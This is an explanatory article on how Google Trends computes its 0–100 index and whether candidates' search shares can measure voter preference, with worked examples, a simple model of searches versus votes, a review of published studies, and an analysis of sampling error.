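# Search shares as a measure of voter preference, and the scaling problems of Google Trends

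## What Google Trends is and how its 0–100 index is calculated

A candidate's search share is the number of searches for that candidate divided by the number of searches for all the candidates in the election. If people search 600 times for one candidate and 400 times for her only rival, her search share is 60%. Forecasters have used search shares as a cheap, daily substitute for polls. They usually get the data from Google Trends, a free website where Google publishes the relative popularity of searches. Google launched the site in 2006, and the data go back to 2004.

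Most of the appeal of Google Trends is practical. Polls cost money and take time, and in many countries they are scarce or unreliable. Search data are free, immediately available to anyone, and cover smaller units of time and place than most surveys, as Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons (2025) note in *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, a review of 360 studies. Erokhin (2025), in *Applying Google trends to analyze electoral Outcomes*, compared searches with results in 42 national elections of 2024 and considers the data particularly valuable where survey infrastructure is limited or changing fast. After Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, polls there showed a public united behind the Kremlin, but the government interferes with surveys and people censor themselves. Researchers who turned to Google searches found signs of widespread dissent and financial stress, according to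 Moon and Barlev (2026), in *Google search data for psychological scientists*. These searches are evidence of the public's mood, which is broader than the voting preferences an election forecaster needs to measure.

Google discourages comparing Trends data with polls. It warns on its help pages that a spike in searches does not mean that a subject is popular or winning, and its data editor includes "Trends are not polls" in *15 tips for getting the most out of Google Trends* (Rogers, 2021).

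A contender's vote share is the percentage of valid ballots that go to that contender. The mean absolute error is the average distance, in percentage points, between forecast and actual vote shares. If a forecaster gives three parties 40%, 35% and 25%, and they win 42%, 30% and 28%, the errors are 2, 5 and 3 points, and the mean absolute error is about 3.3. Whether that is a good result depends on the baseline, a simple forecast such as the latest poll or the previous result that a new method has to beat. The data window is the period of search data used for a forecast. Its width is the number of days in it, and its distance is the number of days left until the vote.

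The 60% in the opening example came from search counts. Google Trends publishes an index from 0 to 100 instead of counts, so forecasters have to calculate search shares from that index.

### From searches to an index

According to its help pages, Google first removes repeated searches by the same person over a short period, so typing a candidate's name twenty times in ten minutes should not count as twenty searches. The pages don't give the length of this period, but someone who searches again a few days later is presumably counted again. Google also leaves out searches that very few people make. *Nowcasting with Google Trends* (Varian, 2022) describes what remains as popular queries from distinct IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. This suggests that a query must come from a minimum number of connections to be included, but Google does not disclose that number.

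Two other filters matter for elections. Google removes queries with apostrophes and other special characters. Read literally, this rule would keep searches for the Texan politician Beto O'Rourke only when voters leave the apostrophe out of his name. Google also excludes searches that its own products make, including the internal searches of AI Mode and AI Overviews, which answer queries with generated text.

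Google filters out the vast majority of irregular activity, such as automated searches, but says it sometimes leaves such searches in on purpose, because removing them would show the people behind them that Google had noticed. A campaign that tried to inflate its candidate's numbers with software would probably fail, but an outsider looking at the index could not be certain that it had.

Google draws a sample from the searches that pass. It handles billions of searches a day, and sampling lets it publish figures within minutes of an event. Because Google renews the sample and adds small random changes to protect privacy, the same request can return somewhat different numbers on different days.

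Google then divides the number of sampled searches for a term by the total number of sampled searches in the same place and period to get the term's search interest. Without this step, the largest places would rank highest, and nearly every term would seem to become more popular over the years because people use Google more.

Search interest is usually a tiny fraction, so Google rescales it. A request is one query to Google Trends, with its terms, its place and its period. Google finds the highest search interest anywhere in the request, sets it to 100, expresses every other value as a percentage of it, and rounds to whole numbers. For a single day:

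index on day t = round(100 × (k_t / n_t) / highest k/n in the request)

Here k_t is the number of sampled searches for the term on day t, and n_t is the number of all sampled searches on that day. The "highest k/n" is the maximum across every day and every term in the request, which causes much of the scaling trouble described below. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) uses the same ratio without the rounding. It averages the ratio over time for each American state and finds that Republican-leaning search terms were generally more common in more Republican states.

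### A worked example

Suppose that Google's sample holds 1,000,000 searches on Monday and 2,000,000 on Tuesday, and that two candidates, A and B, are running.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| All sampled searches | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Searches for A | 500 | 1,200 |
| Searches for B | 250 | 400 |
| Search interest in A | 0.050% | 0.060% |
| Search interest in B | 0.025% | 0.020% |
| Index for A, both in one request | 83 | 100 |
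| Index for B, both in one request | 42 | 33 |
| Index for B, requested alone | 100 | 80 |

The highest search interest in the joint request is A's 0.060% on Tuesday, which Google sets to 100. A's Monday figure is 0.050 / 0.060, or 83.3%, which Google rounds to 83. B's figures are 41.7 and 33.3, which become 42 and 33. If the forecaster requests B alone, the peak is B's Monday figure, so B scores 100 on Monday and 80 on Tuesday.

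Searches for A rose by 140% from Monday to Tuesday, but A's index rose by only about 20%. Searches for B rose by 60%, but B's index fell from 42 to 33. Both results occurred because the total number of searches doubled on Tuesday. According to the Google News Initiative's *Google Trends* lesson for journalists, a falling line means that a term's share of searches has fallen, and the number of searches for it may well have risen. Daily totals do not double overnight in practice, but the number of Google searches has grown enormously since 2004, so a forecaster who compares elections years apart faces the same effect.

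Users also cannot work out search counts from the index. If every search count in the table were multiplied by a thousand, the index would stay the same. A score of 100 marks the highest share of searches in the request. For candidate A, that was six in every ten thousand searches, but it could also be a much larger fraction or a smaller one. Rogers advises users to get a sense of scale by adding a subject that people search for steadily, such as the weather, his own favorite.

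Search shares can be estimated from the index without the search counts. On any one day n is the same for both candidates, so it cancels, and A's search interest divided by the sum for both candidates equals A's searches divided by the searches for both. On Monday the true share is 500 / 750, or 66.7%, and the share calculated from the index is 83 / (83 + 42), or 66.4%. On Tuesday the true share is 75.0% and the index share is 75.2%. The differences are due to rounding.

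This works only if both candidates are in the same request. A forecaster who downloads A and B separately gets 83 for A and 100 for B on Monday. Combining those numbers gives A a share of 45%, which wrongly puts B ahead. The forecaster could not spot the error from the downloaded files, because each series is valid on its own scale.

The scale also shifts when the period changes. Varian gives a simple example in *Can Google Trends Data Be Replicated?*. Values of 1,000 and 2,000 become 50 and 100, but once a value of 3,000 is added, the three become 33, 67 and 100. In an election, a televised debate might produce the new high. If search interest in A reached 0.120% on Wednesday, a new request for all three days would show A at 42 and 50 for Monday and Tuesday, instead of the earlier 83 and 100, and B at 21 and 17, although search behavior on those two days has not changed. The ratios between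 the values stay the same, apart from rounding, but a forecaster who adds Wednesday's figure to the end of Tuesday's file will get a meaningless series, because the two requests use different scales.

Adding another search term can have the same effect. In Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends*, the learner looks up veganism, notes when searches peaked, and then sees the high points move after adding a second diet to the graph.

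### What a 0 means

A day can have a 0 for three reasons. There may have been no searches, or so few that the value fell below the undisclosed threshold under which Google reports 0. The final rounding also turns anything under half a percent of the request's peak into 0. In the example, a third candidate with five searches on Tuesday would have an index of 0.4, which Google would report as 0.

Rounding can reduce an entire series to zeros. In *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series*, West (2020) requested worldwide search interest in five Bavarian towns for all of 2019. Munich was by far the most popular, and Arnstorf, the least popular, came back as 0 throughout the year even though people had searched for it. West later estimated Arnstorf's search interest at roughly 0.003% of that of "facebook", compared with 2% for Munich. On a scale where Munich is 100, Arnstorf would be about 0.15,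 which rounds to 0.

A minor party requested together with a famous front-runner has the same problem as Arnstorf. Its search share will be 0% for days or weeks, and a forecaster who takes this figure literally will predict no votes for a party that may win several percent. Requesting the minor party on its own restores the detail, but the values are then on a different scale from the front-runner's. If a term is too rare even for that, the site may show no graph, and Google suggests checking the spelling or choosing a longer period.

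Small positive values also call for caution, because the random changes that Google adds for privacy are most visible for terms with few searches. Google warns that an isolated spike in the series for such a term may not reflect any searches.

### Terms, topics and categories

So far k has stood for "searches for the candidate". Which searches it includes depends on whether the user chooses a search term or a topic.

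Google Trends counts searches that contain the words in a search term, in any order and with other words around them. According to Google's *Compare Trends search terms*, "banana" includes searches for "banana sandwich", and "banana sandwich" includes searches for "peanut butter sandwich with banana". Quotation marks restrict the count to the exact phrase. A search term for a person with a common name can therefore include unrelated searches. For example, "harris" counts searches for both Kamala Harris and Harris Teeter, an American supermarket chain.

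A search term excludes misspellings, synonyms and plurals, so searches that misspell "Buttigieg" don't count toward the candidate's name. Google's *Search tips for Trends* suggests joining variants with a plus sign, as in "center + centre + centere". A minus sign excludes searches containing a word, so "harris -teeter" would exclude searches for the supermarket Harris Teeter. Trends matches words regardless of what the searcher meant by them. In Google's own example, a search for "tennis without shoes" counts toward "tennis shoes".

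A topic groups spellings, translations and related phrases that Google assigns to one subject. The topic for London, for example, includes searches for "Londres", its Spanish name. Rogers recommends using topics wherever they exist, and they are convenient in a country whose voters search in several languages, but only 12% of the studies reviewed by Hölzl and colleagues used them. One reason for hesitation, as Moon and Barlev point out, is that Google does not disclose which searches go into a topic or how it combines them, so a user cannot check whether two candidates' topics are equally broad. In a small test, Hölzl and colleagues compared a topic with the identical search term. In places the topic scored lower than the term, which should be impossible if the topic includes every search for the term plus others.

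When calculating a search share, it is probably safest to measure every candidate the same way. Google advises in its lessons comparing topics with topics and terms with terms. Mixing them could count searches with foreign spellings and typing errors for one candidate but not the other.

Users can also filter searches by category, which helps when a word has several meanings. Google's *Refine Trends results by category* gives the example of "jaguar", which can mean an animal or a car. Party names can be ambiguous too. Germany's Greens are "die Grünen", and "grüne" is an everyday word for a color. Choosing a category for law and government should exclude most searches for things like green paint and garden furniture, but users have to trust how Google sorts each search into a category.

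### Time, place and the limits of a request

The formula above describes change over time, where 100 is the day, week or month with the highest search interest. Google Trends also ranks regions on a separate scale, where 100 is the region with the highest search interest over the whole period. Because search interest is again a share of all searches, a region can have more searches for a candidate and still score lower. For example, if 600 of 1,000,000 searches in a small state are for a candidate, and 9,000 of 20,000,000 in a large one, the small state has the higher search interest (0.060% against 0.045%) and scores 100. The large state scores 75, despite having fifteen times as many searches for the candidate. According to Google's *Explore results by region*, a region left blank on the map need not lack interest in the term, which may just be more popular elsewhere.

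Values on the map cannbe compared directly with values on the graph. A 60 for Ohio on the map and a 60 for the second week of October on the graph are relative to different maximums, and no Google Trends request returns regions and dates scaled to a common one. Tracking each state from day to day, as an American presidential forecast requires, therefore means rescaling the data first.

Google also limits the number of terms in one request, and for years the maximum was five. Erokhin therefore kept only the five strongest contenders in elections that had more, and he picked them by their actual results, which a forecaster working before the vote could not have done. In January 2026 Google announced a redesigned version of Explore, the page where users enter their requests, that accepts up to eight terms. *An easier way to explore Search trends with Gemini* (Kalush, 2026) described a gradual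 launch that began on desktop computers. *Google Trends Lets You Compare 220% More Search Terms*, from the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable (2026), noted that by August the help pages allowed eight groups of up to 50 terms each, with the terms in a group joined by plus signs, while the classic page still allowed only five groups of 25. The new page gained its category filter only in September, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Trends Explore Page Adds Category Filtering* (2026). Eight terms are enough for most parliamentary elections, but a crowded American primary can have more than eight candidates.

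Google Trends provides coarser data for longer periods. According to Hölzl and colleagues, it gives values by the minute for the past four hours, by the hour for up to seven days, by the day for about nine months, and by the week for up to five years. Nine months of daily values cover the main part of most campaigns, but not the whole time between elections. A forecaster who wants to test a method on earlier votes therefore needs a separate request for each, scaled to its own peak. However, Google Trends can compare two different periods in a single request if they are equally long, such as the last 90 days of two campaigns.

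When a day begins in Google Trends data depends on the length of the period requested. For periods of 30 days or more, Google Trends uses Coordinated Universal Time, in which a new day begins at 7 or 8 p.m. in New York. It therefore counts searches that New Yorkers make late on the Monday before a Tuesday election as Tuesday searches. Data that include that last evening must run through Tuesday, which also takes in most of election day. For periods of seven days or less, Google Trends uses the time zone of the user's browser, so two people in different countries who request the final week of the same campaign may get days that begin and end at different times.

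Some of these restrictions come more from the website than from the data. Google (2025) has begun testing an API that keeps the same scale across requests, but like the website, it reports search interest rather than the number of searches.

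## Why a search for a candidate might signal a vote, and why it might not

Even if Google published exact search counts, a forecaster would still have to work out why people had searched. Supporters may look up their candidate to find a rally, watch a speech or donate. Undecided voters may research a candidate they are considering. Yasseri and Bright (2013), in *Can electoral popularity be predicted using socially generated big data?*, rely mainly on undecided voters. People who look for information have probably not made up their minds completely, so a search for a candidate shortly before an election suggests that the searcher may be considering voting for that candidate.

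People may also reveal in their searches what they would hide from a pollster. Someone who likes a candidate their neighbors despise might tell an interviewer they are undecided, but still look up the candidate's speeches. Hölzl and colleagues point out that searchers have an incentive to be truthful, because an honest query gets them the information they want.

But people also search for candidates they would never vote for. A scandal attracts readers who only want to know what happened. Voters look up a newcomer to find out who she is, but they already know what the incumbent stands for and have less need to look him up. Fans of a candidate who was famous before entering politics still search for old television clips. Opponents search because they are angry or worried, and a court case or an illness can keep a candidate in the news and people searching for weeks. Some searches that match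 a candidate's name are for something else, such as the supermarket chain Harris Teeter rather than Kamala Harris.

The wording of a query seldom reveals why someone searched for a candidate. Voters sometimes type "I love Trump" or "I hate Clinton", but such searches are too rare to predict results, according to an October 2016 New York Times op-ed on the presidential election by the economists Gabriel and Stephens-Davidowitz.

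### A model of searches and votes

A small model shows how much these other searches matter. Let v_j be candidate j's share of the vote. Let a_j be the average number of searches for j by each of j's supporters, and b_j the average number by each person who votes for someone else. Then the number of searches for j, per voter, is:

v_j·a_j + (1 − v_j)·b_j

The formula ignores people who search but don't vote. Suppose A has 40% of the vote and B has 60%, and both candidates' supporters search equally often. B's voters are fairly curious about A, but A's voters have little interest in B.

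| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 40% | 60% |
| Searches per supporter (a) | 1 | 1 |
| Searches per other voter (b) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Searches by supporters, per 100 voters | 40 | 60 |
| Searches by other voters, per 100 voters | 30 | 8 |
| All searches, per 100 voters | 70 | 68 |
| Search share | 50.7% | 49.3% |

A leads in searches and loses the election by 20 points.

Search shares equal vote shares only if every candidate receives the same number of searches per vote. That number is a_j + b_j·(1 − v_j)/v_j, where v_j is candidate j's vote share, a_j is the average number of searches for j per supporter, and b_j is the average per voter who supports someone else. This happens most simply when people search only for the candidate they support, and all supporters search equally often.

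Search shares can differ from vote shares even when the candidates have equal rates. If a is 1 and b is 0.5 for both A and B, A gets 70 searches per 100 voters and B gets 80, so A's search share is 46.7%, well above its 40% vote share. Searches by other voters pull the shares toward an even split, which overstates support for small parties in particular. With five parties and the same rates, a party with 5% of the vote would get 17.5% of the searches. This may be one reason Yasseri and Bright found that Google searches greatly overstated support for Germany's Free Democrats, who won 4.8% of the vote in 2013.

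The errors can also cancel out. If b were 0.2 for A and 0.45 for B, A's search share would be exactly 40%. But this would require B's opponents to be more than twice as curious about B as A's opponents are about A, and there is no reason to expect those numbers.

A forecaster who only wants to know whether a candidate is gaining or losing needs a weaker condition. Suppose that all the a's and b's stay constant, and that each candidate's supporters search for that candidate more than other voters do. Then in a two-candidate race a rise in vote share always produces a rise in search share. (Strictly, it is enough that a_A·a_B is larger than b_A·b_B.) The size of the effect is:

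change in A's search share per point of vote share = (a_A·a_B − b_A·b_B) / (searches per voter for both candidates)²

In the example this is (1 − 0.1) / 1.38², or about 0.47. If A climbs from 40% to 45% of the vote, A's search share also rises, but only from 50.7% to 53.1%, about half as much.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons between states. If the rates are the same in every state, a candidate's search share will be highest where the candidate's support is highest, even if it misstates the level of support in every state. Hölzl and colleagues similarly require that differences in searches, over time or between regions, come from people who themselves hold the attitude or plan the behavior being studied.

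Search rates are unlikely to stay constant during an election campaign. Suppose a scandal lowers A's support by two points to 38% and also makes B's voters more curious about A, raising b for A from 0.5 to 0.8. A's search share then jumps to 55.7%. Hölzl and colleagues note that search volumes often fluctuate widely while attitudes are fairly stable, which suggests that much of the day-to-day movement in search shares comes from changing rates.

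The rates probably also differed between states in 2016. Americans were making two searches about Donald Trump for every one about Hillary Clinton, and Refinery29 asked in the headline of *More People Are Googling Donald Trump These Days* (2016) whether this meant he could win. In each of the three previous presidential elections, the candidate with the most searches had also received the most votes. But Gabriel and Stephens-Davidowitz found that, taken literally, the searches in each state predicted that Trump would win everywhere, with his biggest margins in heavily Democratic Vermont and California. The two economists concluded that Trump provoked strong reactions, and that many Clinton voters were anxiously looking up his chances. Trump won the presidency, but with slightly less than half of the two-party vote, compared with two-thirds of the searches.

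Hostile searches weren't a reliable guide either. Alabama had a huge number of negative searches about Trump, although it was certain to vote for him. Gabriel and Stephens-Davidowitz suspected that these searches came from African-American voters, who were too few to turn the state Democratic.

### Searches as attention

Researchers have tested search data against attention, attitudes and intentions. Attention is the time and effort that people spend on a subject. In *Public Attention and Head-to-Head Campaign Fundraising*, Ellis, Ripberger and Swearingen contrast it with opinion, which is what people think about the subject. A voter may have a firm opinion of a candidate without having given her much thought, or may read about her for hours without forming one.

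Attention is the easiest of the three to connect to searches, because someone who searches for a candidate is paying the candidate at least some attention. Swearingen and Ripberger (2014), in *Google Insights and U.S. Senate Elections*, compared searches for opposing Senate candidates and concluded that the relative number of searches behaves as a valid measure of public attention should, including when they added it to a standard statistical model of Senate results. According to Stiles and Grogan-Myers's summary of the study in *Assessing Criterion Validity of Using Internet Searches*, the relative number of searches also helped to predict who won.

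Swearingen, Stiles and Finneran (2019), in *Here’s Looking at You*, found a similar link in presidential primaries. Among 51 candidates on the ballot in the Iowa caucuses between 2004 and 2016, those with a larger share of the searches tended to do better in Iowa, in New Hampshire and in the contested primaries as a whole. This held even after the researchers controlled for factors such as money and endorsements, and for either polls or media coverage. Their explanation is that searches reflect support spreading among people who know each other. Primary voters can't simply choose by party, and they rarely back someone whom nobody around them supports, but more of them join in as they hear about a candidate from several people they know. This is plausible, but the regressions show only a correlation between searches and votes, and candidates who are already popular for other reasons may also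 attract more searches.

A link between attention and votes therefore doesn't prove that searchers are supporters. Ellis and colleagues looked at campaign donations, a much closer measure of support. For 177 Senate races from 2004 to 2014, they averaged each candidate's Google Trends index in the candidate's state over the election year, then subtracted the Republican's average from the Democrat's. Across all races, a lead in searches had no significant relationship with a lead in fundraising. The relationship was significant in races without an incumbent, where donors and voters tend to know less about the candidates. This fits the idea that people look up unfamiliar candidates when deciding whether to support them.

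Searches were also closely tied to the news. The correlation between the candidates' lead in searches and their lead in newspaper mentions was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Searches prompted by bad news about a candidate are unlikely to be a good sign for them. In Virginia's 2006 Senate race, the Republican incumbent, George Allen, called a volunteer for his opponent, Jim Webb, "macaca", a racial slur, on camera. Searches for Allen soared, but he fell far behind Webb in donations from individuals and lost the election. Ellis and colleagues found that between January and September, Allen's advantage in fundraising tended to be smaller when his advantage in searches was larger. However, Allen had struggled to turn attention into money before the incident too, and the researchers could not show statistically that the incident had changed the relationship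 between searches and fundraising.

Other researchers have compared searches with what people say in surveys about their awareness and concerns. Stiles and Grogan-Myers used a 2005 telephone survey that asked Americans whether they had heard of three Supreme Court decisions, on displays of the Ten Commandments, medical marijuana and the death penalty for juveniles. The survey had four waves of about 300 people each. Searches on the subject predicted awareness in two of the three statistical models.

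The political scientist Jonathan Mellon tested search terms against surveys of issue salience, or how important the public considers an issue. According to Hölzl and colleagues, he found that carefully chosen terms could track the salience of immigration, terrorism and the economy, but many terms that had seemed just as sensible failed. One problem is that people use different words for the same thing. In 2020, people could search for the pandemic as "coronavirus", "covid" or "pandemic", and a shift from one word to another would look like a change in concern. Candidates' names are more stable, but Mellon's results are still a reason not to trust a search term just because it seems obvious. Even a term that tracks salience doesn't show what voters prefer, since someone who cares a lot about immigration may want either more or less of it.

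### Searches as attitudes

The best-known evidence that searches can reveal attitudes comes from *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate* (Stephens-Davidowitz, 2014). Racial prejudice is hard to measure with surveys because many people won't admit to it. Stephens-Davidowitz argued that people are more candid with Google because they search online, probably alone, and without an interviewer. As evidence, he noted that Americans included "porn" in more searches than "weather", while only about 20% of respondents to a large national survey said they had watched a pornographic movie in the past year.

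Seth Stephens-Davidowitz measured the percentage of each area's Google searches from 2004 to 2007 that included a slur against Black Americans. He left out later years because dislike of Barack Obama, who ran in 2008, could have caused some of those searches. His data covered 196 media markets (regions that share local television stations), which contained more than 99% of American voters. For each market, he compared Obama's share of the two-party vote in 2008 with the share that John Kerry, a white Democrat, won in 2004.

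Obama improved less on Kerry's vote share, or fell below it, in areas where the slur was more common in searches. In a market where the slur's search rate was one standard deviation above average, he got about 1.5 percentage points less than the model would otherwise predict. Stephens-Davidowitz estimated that racial animus reduced Obama's share of the national vote by 4.2 percentage points in 2008 and 4.0 in 2012, using the most tolerant areas as the baseline. These estimates are 1.5 to 3 times as large as those from surveys.

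People may search for a slur without being racist, for example to learn what it means or to find song lyrics. Such searches cause no bias if they are equally common everywhere, which is again the condition of constant rates. Stephens-Davidowitz used more innocent words to show that a measure can work even when many of the searches are irrelevant. The frequency of "God" in searches explained 65% of the variation between states in the share of people who believe in God, although the most common search with that word was for the video game *God of War*. The frequency of "gun" explained 62% of the variation in gun ownership.

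The New Republic's *Study: Racism Cost Obama Millions of Votes. Unlikely* argued that many liberal candidates might have had the same trouble as Obama in the South and Appalachia, where Democrats had been losing ground since long before he ran and where people searched for the slur most often. But in Stephens-Davidowitz's 2014 paper, the result survived controls for long-term trends in Democratic voting, and markets with more racist searches did not turn significantly against Democrats in House elections. In February 2008 polls that matched Obama and Clinton separately against the Republican John McCain, Obama also did worse than Clinton among white voters in states with more racist searches. These checks make a purely regional explanation less likely, though Clinton was unusually popular in Appalachia that year and so was not a typical liberal candidate.

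The study gives good support to the candor argument for searches that themselves express something taboo. The argument is harder to apply to search shares, because a candidate's supporters and opponents type the same name, so their candor is of little help to a forecaster. Someone who types a racial slur may be revealing an embarrassing attitude, but someone who types "Trump" could be a secret admirer, a committed opponent or a student researching an assignment.

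Searches for political ideas may separate the two sides better than searches for candidates' names. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* uses 400 partisan search terms, derived from phrases that one party's members of Congress used much more than the other's in tweets and speeches. "Clean energy", for example, counts as a liberal term, even when a homeowner searches for it while comparing solar panels. For each state, the researchers subtracted the popularity of the Democratic terms from that of the Republican ones and compared the result with the Republican lead in the 2020 presidential vote. The correlation was 0.49, so the searches accounted for about a quarter of the variation in that lead between states. This is too weak to predict the winner of a close state. The result also comes from a single election, so it can't show whether a change in these searches would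 indicate a change in votes.

### Searches as intentions

An intention is a plan to act. Election forecasters care about two of them: whether people will vote at all, and for whom.

Polls are poor at measuring whether people will vote. Stephens-Davidowitz (2013), in *Who Will Vote?*, cites research in which 67% of people who did not end up voting had told pollsters they were almost certain to vote. He reasoned that habitual voters already know how to vote, while occasional voters have to look up where to go or how to register. An increase in such searches should therefore indicate higher turnout.

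To test this, he calculated how much the percentage of each state's October searches that included "vote" or "voting" had changed from four years earlier. He compared this with the change in turnout in 46 states, leaving out four whose location data seemed faulty. The change in searches explained 21% of the differences between states in how turnout changed from 2004 to 2008, and 43% between the 2006 and 2010 midterms. For 2008, the relationship hardly changed when he accounted for voter registration and early voting.

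On the morning of the 2012 election, Stephens-Davidowitz published predictions for the same 46 states. This was a harder test because he could no longer adjust the method to fit the results. The predictions explained only 6% of the variation in turnout change across states when every state counted equally, and 25% when larger states counted for more. He predicted 69.7% turnout in Alaska, but actual turnout was 58.9%. Searches about voting and turnout both fell nationwide from 2008 to 2012, although he had assumed that the drop in searches meant nothing.

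He was better at predicting who would vote. Some pollsters expected Black voters to make up a smaller share of the electorate than in 2008. He correctly predicted that their share would stay at 13%, because searches about voting had not dropped in areas with large Black populations. Such predictions can improve a poll's assumptions about who will turn out, but they don't directly show which candidate a searcher prefers.

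The evidence on that second intention is thinner. Gabriel and Stephens-Davidowitz looked at searches that contain both candidates' names, like "Trump Clinton polls". In 2016, 12% of searches with "Trump" also included "Clinton", and more than a quarter of those with "Clinton" also included "Trump". Each of these queries counts as a search for both candidates, so ordinary search shares can't show which one the searcher prefers. But the economists found that people are significantly more likely to type the name of the candidate they support first. In the three previous elections, the candidate whose name came first more often had won the most votes, and the order also predicted how individual states would vote.

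Name order offers a way around the problem of curiosity, since a supporter and an opponent who both search for the debate may still reveal different preferences by which name they type first. But the op-ed gives no figures for the strength of the relationship. More people typed "Trump" before "Clinton" in 2016, and the economists thought that some Clinton supporters might do so because Trump dominated the campaign. They suggested that he might beat his polls in Iowa and Nevada. He beat them easily in Iowa, but in Nevada Clinton did slightly better than the final polls had indicated and won the state.

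### Google's warning and the use of an imperfect signal

Google warns that Trends is not a poll and rejects the idea that its data measure voting intentions. In *Covering politics with Google Trends*, a Google News Initiative lesson for journalists, Google states that "search interest has no bearing on voter intention." People may search for a party or politician for many reasons without planning to vote for them. Google's advice in its help pages is a little milder, suggesting that users consider Trends data as one data point among others.

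An individual search is no evidence of a vote, as the lesson says, but "no bearing" is too strong a claim about searches in the aggregate. Searches about how to vote are at least somewhat related to turnout, and searches for a candidate have correlated with votes in primaries and Senate elections. Stephens-Davidowitz told the Harvard Gazette (2012) that Google data are an imperfect predictor that can complement traditional polls, and Google's own help pages give similar advice.

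Search data can improve a forecast even if it is less accurate than the polls, as long as its errors differ from theirs. Suppose that polls typically miss by 3 points and a forecast from searches by 6, that neither is biased toward one side, and that their errors are unrelated. The best combination gives the polls a weight of 80% and the searches 20%, and its typical error is about 2.7 points, a modest improvement on the polls alone. But if the two errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the searches would be zero. If searches overstate support for famous or scandalous candidates, including them could also make the forecast worse, unless the forecaster can estimate that bias and correct for it.

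A more useful test is therefore whether searches predict polling errors, rather than whether they match the result. Gabriel and Stephens-Davidowitz report that searches did predict these errors in 2012. Mitt Romney, Obama's Republican opponent, beat the final forecasts of the polling analyst Nate Silver in the states where people most often typed Romney's name before Obama's, and Obama beat them where his name most often came first. Searches about voting have been less consistent predictors. In 31 Senate races in 2010, Democrats did better relative to Silver's forecasts where those searches had risen more, but Stephens-Davidowitz found no such relationship in the presidential elections of 2008 and 2012.

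## Why the same request gives different numbers

Google keeps renewing the sample it uses to calculate its index, so the same request sent on different days will often return different numbers, even for dates long past.

Polls have the same problem, but pollsters report how many people took part, so readers can work out a margin of error. Google discloses neither its sample size nor a margin of error. Silk's fact check for the Australian news agency AAP, *Bondi attacker search data is static, not a conspiracy*, puts the sample at about 10% of all searches but gives no source.

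The accuracy of a Google Trends figure depends on how many searches for that term are in the sample. Google considers its sample sufficient because it handles so many searches, which is a good argument for common searches. But a sample of many millions could contain only a handful of searches for a minor candidate in a small state.

### The size of the sampling error

Let n be the number of sampled searches and p the term's true share of all searches. On average, the sample will contain np searches for the term. The actual number, k, varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For a rare term, 1 − p is almost 1 and np is close to k, so the standard deviation is about √k. Dividing by k gives the relative standard error:

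relative standard error ≈ √k / k = 1/√k

| Searches for the term in the sample (k) | Relative standard error |
|---|---|
| 25 | 20% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 400 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a term that should appear 25 times will usually appear between 15 and 35 times. That is a wide range for a forecaster looking for a change of a few percent.

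Google samples without replacement, so k strictly follows a hypergeometric distribution (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025, *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*). This multiplies the error by √(1 − f), where f is the fraction of searches that Google samples. If f is 10%, the error is only 5% smaller than in the table.

For a search share, the important number is K, the number of sampled searches for all the contenders together. Each of these searches is either for the candidate or for a rival, so a candidate with a share s has a standard error of:

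√(s(1 − s)/K)

With s = 0.5 and K = 400, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, the same as for a poll of 400 randomly chosen voters. In a two-candidate race, the standard error of the lead is twice as large, 5 points, because every point that one candidate gains is a point the other loses. For a candidate with 5% of the searches, the standard error is only 1.1 points, but that is more than a fifth of the candidate's share.

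Forecasters don't know k or K, but they can use the first formula in reverse. If a term's value for a given day typically varies by 10% between downloads, and the peak is stable, that day's sample probably contains about 100 searches for the term.

### How a noisy peak changes every other value

Google divides all the values in a request by the highest one, so sampling error in the peak affects the entire series. If a sample contains 50 searches for a candidate on a quiet day and 100 on the day of a debate, the quiet day's index is 50. If the next sample still has 50 on the quiet day but 115 on the debate day, the quiet day's index falls to 43. With 90 on the debate day, it rises to 56. The relative standard error of a value below the peak is about √(1/k_t + 1/k_peak), where k_t and k_peak are the numbers of sampled searches on that day and on the peak day. For the first sample it is 17%,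 compared with 14% if only the quiet day's count varied.

The peak is also likely to be too high, because the day with the highest count is often one that chance has inflated. If true search interest stays flat for 90 days and the sample contains 100 searches a day on average, the highest day will have roughly 125. Google sets that day to 100, and the average day gets about 80. The graph will show ups and downs and a clear peak, although interest never changed.

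*Of babies, bathwater, and big data* replies to a researcher who warned of big problems with Google Trends data after getting strange results for the name Jakob Scharf in Denmark. A rare name in a small country produces large differences between samples, and the paper explains part of the dispute by noting that scaling can make these differences worse.

Search shares largely avoid this problem because the peak cancels out when both candidates are in one request. The error still matters to a forecaster who follows a single candidate's index across downloads.

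### What researchers found when they repeated requests

In *Is Google Trends a quality data source?*, Cebrián and Domenech (2022) requested data on travel searches for Graz, Innsbruck, Salzburg and Vienna on six days in February and March 2021. The period requested ended in 2017, so new searches could not have changed the data. The correlations between the first download and the later ones ranged from 0.79 to 0.94; identical data would have given 1. They then used each download in the same model to forecast tourist arrivals. For Graz, the highest and lowest forecasts for the next month differed by 2,681 arrivals, about 5% of the monthly average.

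In *Experimental Evaluation of Scale, and Patterns of Systematic Inconsistencies in Google Trends*, Behnen, Kessler and colleagues repeated requests for three German words over several weeks, using 16 different periods. "Sofa" was the most popular, followed by "dachdecker" (roofer). People rarely searched for "Kurzarbeit", a scheme for shortening working hours instead of laying people off, until the pandemic. The table shows how much the values for the same point in time varied between downloads, as an average percentage of their mean.

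| | Hourly values | Daily values | Weekly values | Monthly values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 87.4% | 5.8% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Dachdecker | 33.3% | 12.8% | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| Kurzarbeit | 38.4% | 34.2% | 75.4% | 100.9% |

Sampling theory explains much of this variation. Daily values vary more than weekly ones because each covers fewer searches, and on a daily scale the rarest word varies most. "Kurzarbeit" varies more over longer periods because many of its values are zero, and a change from 0 to 1 is very large in percentage terms. Values for a politician who is unknown until a campaign begins could vary for the same reason.

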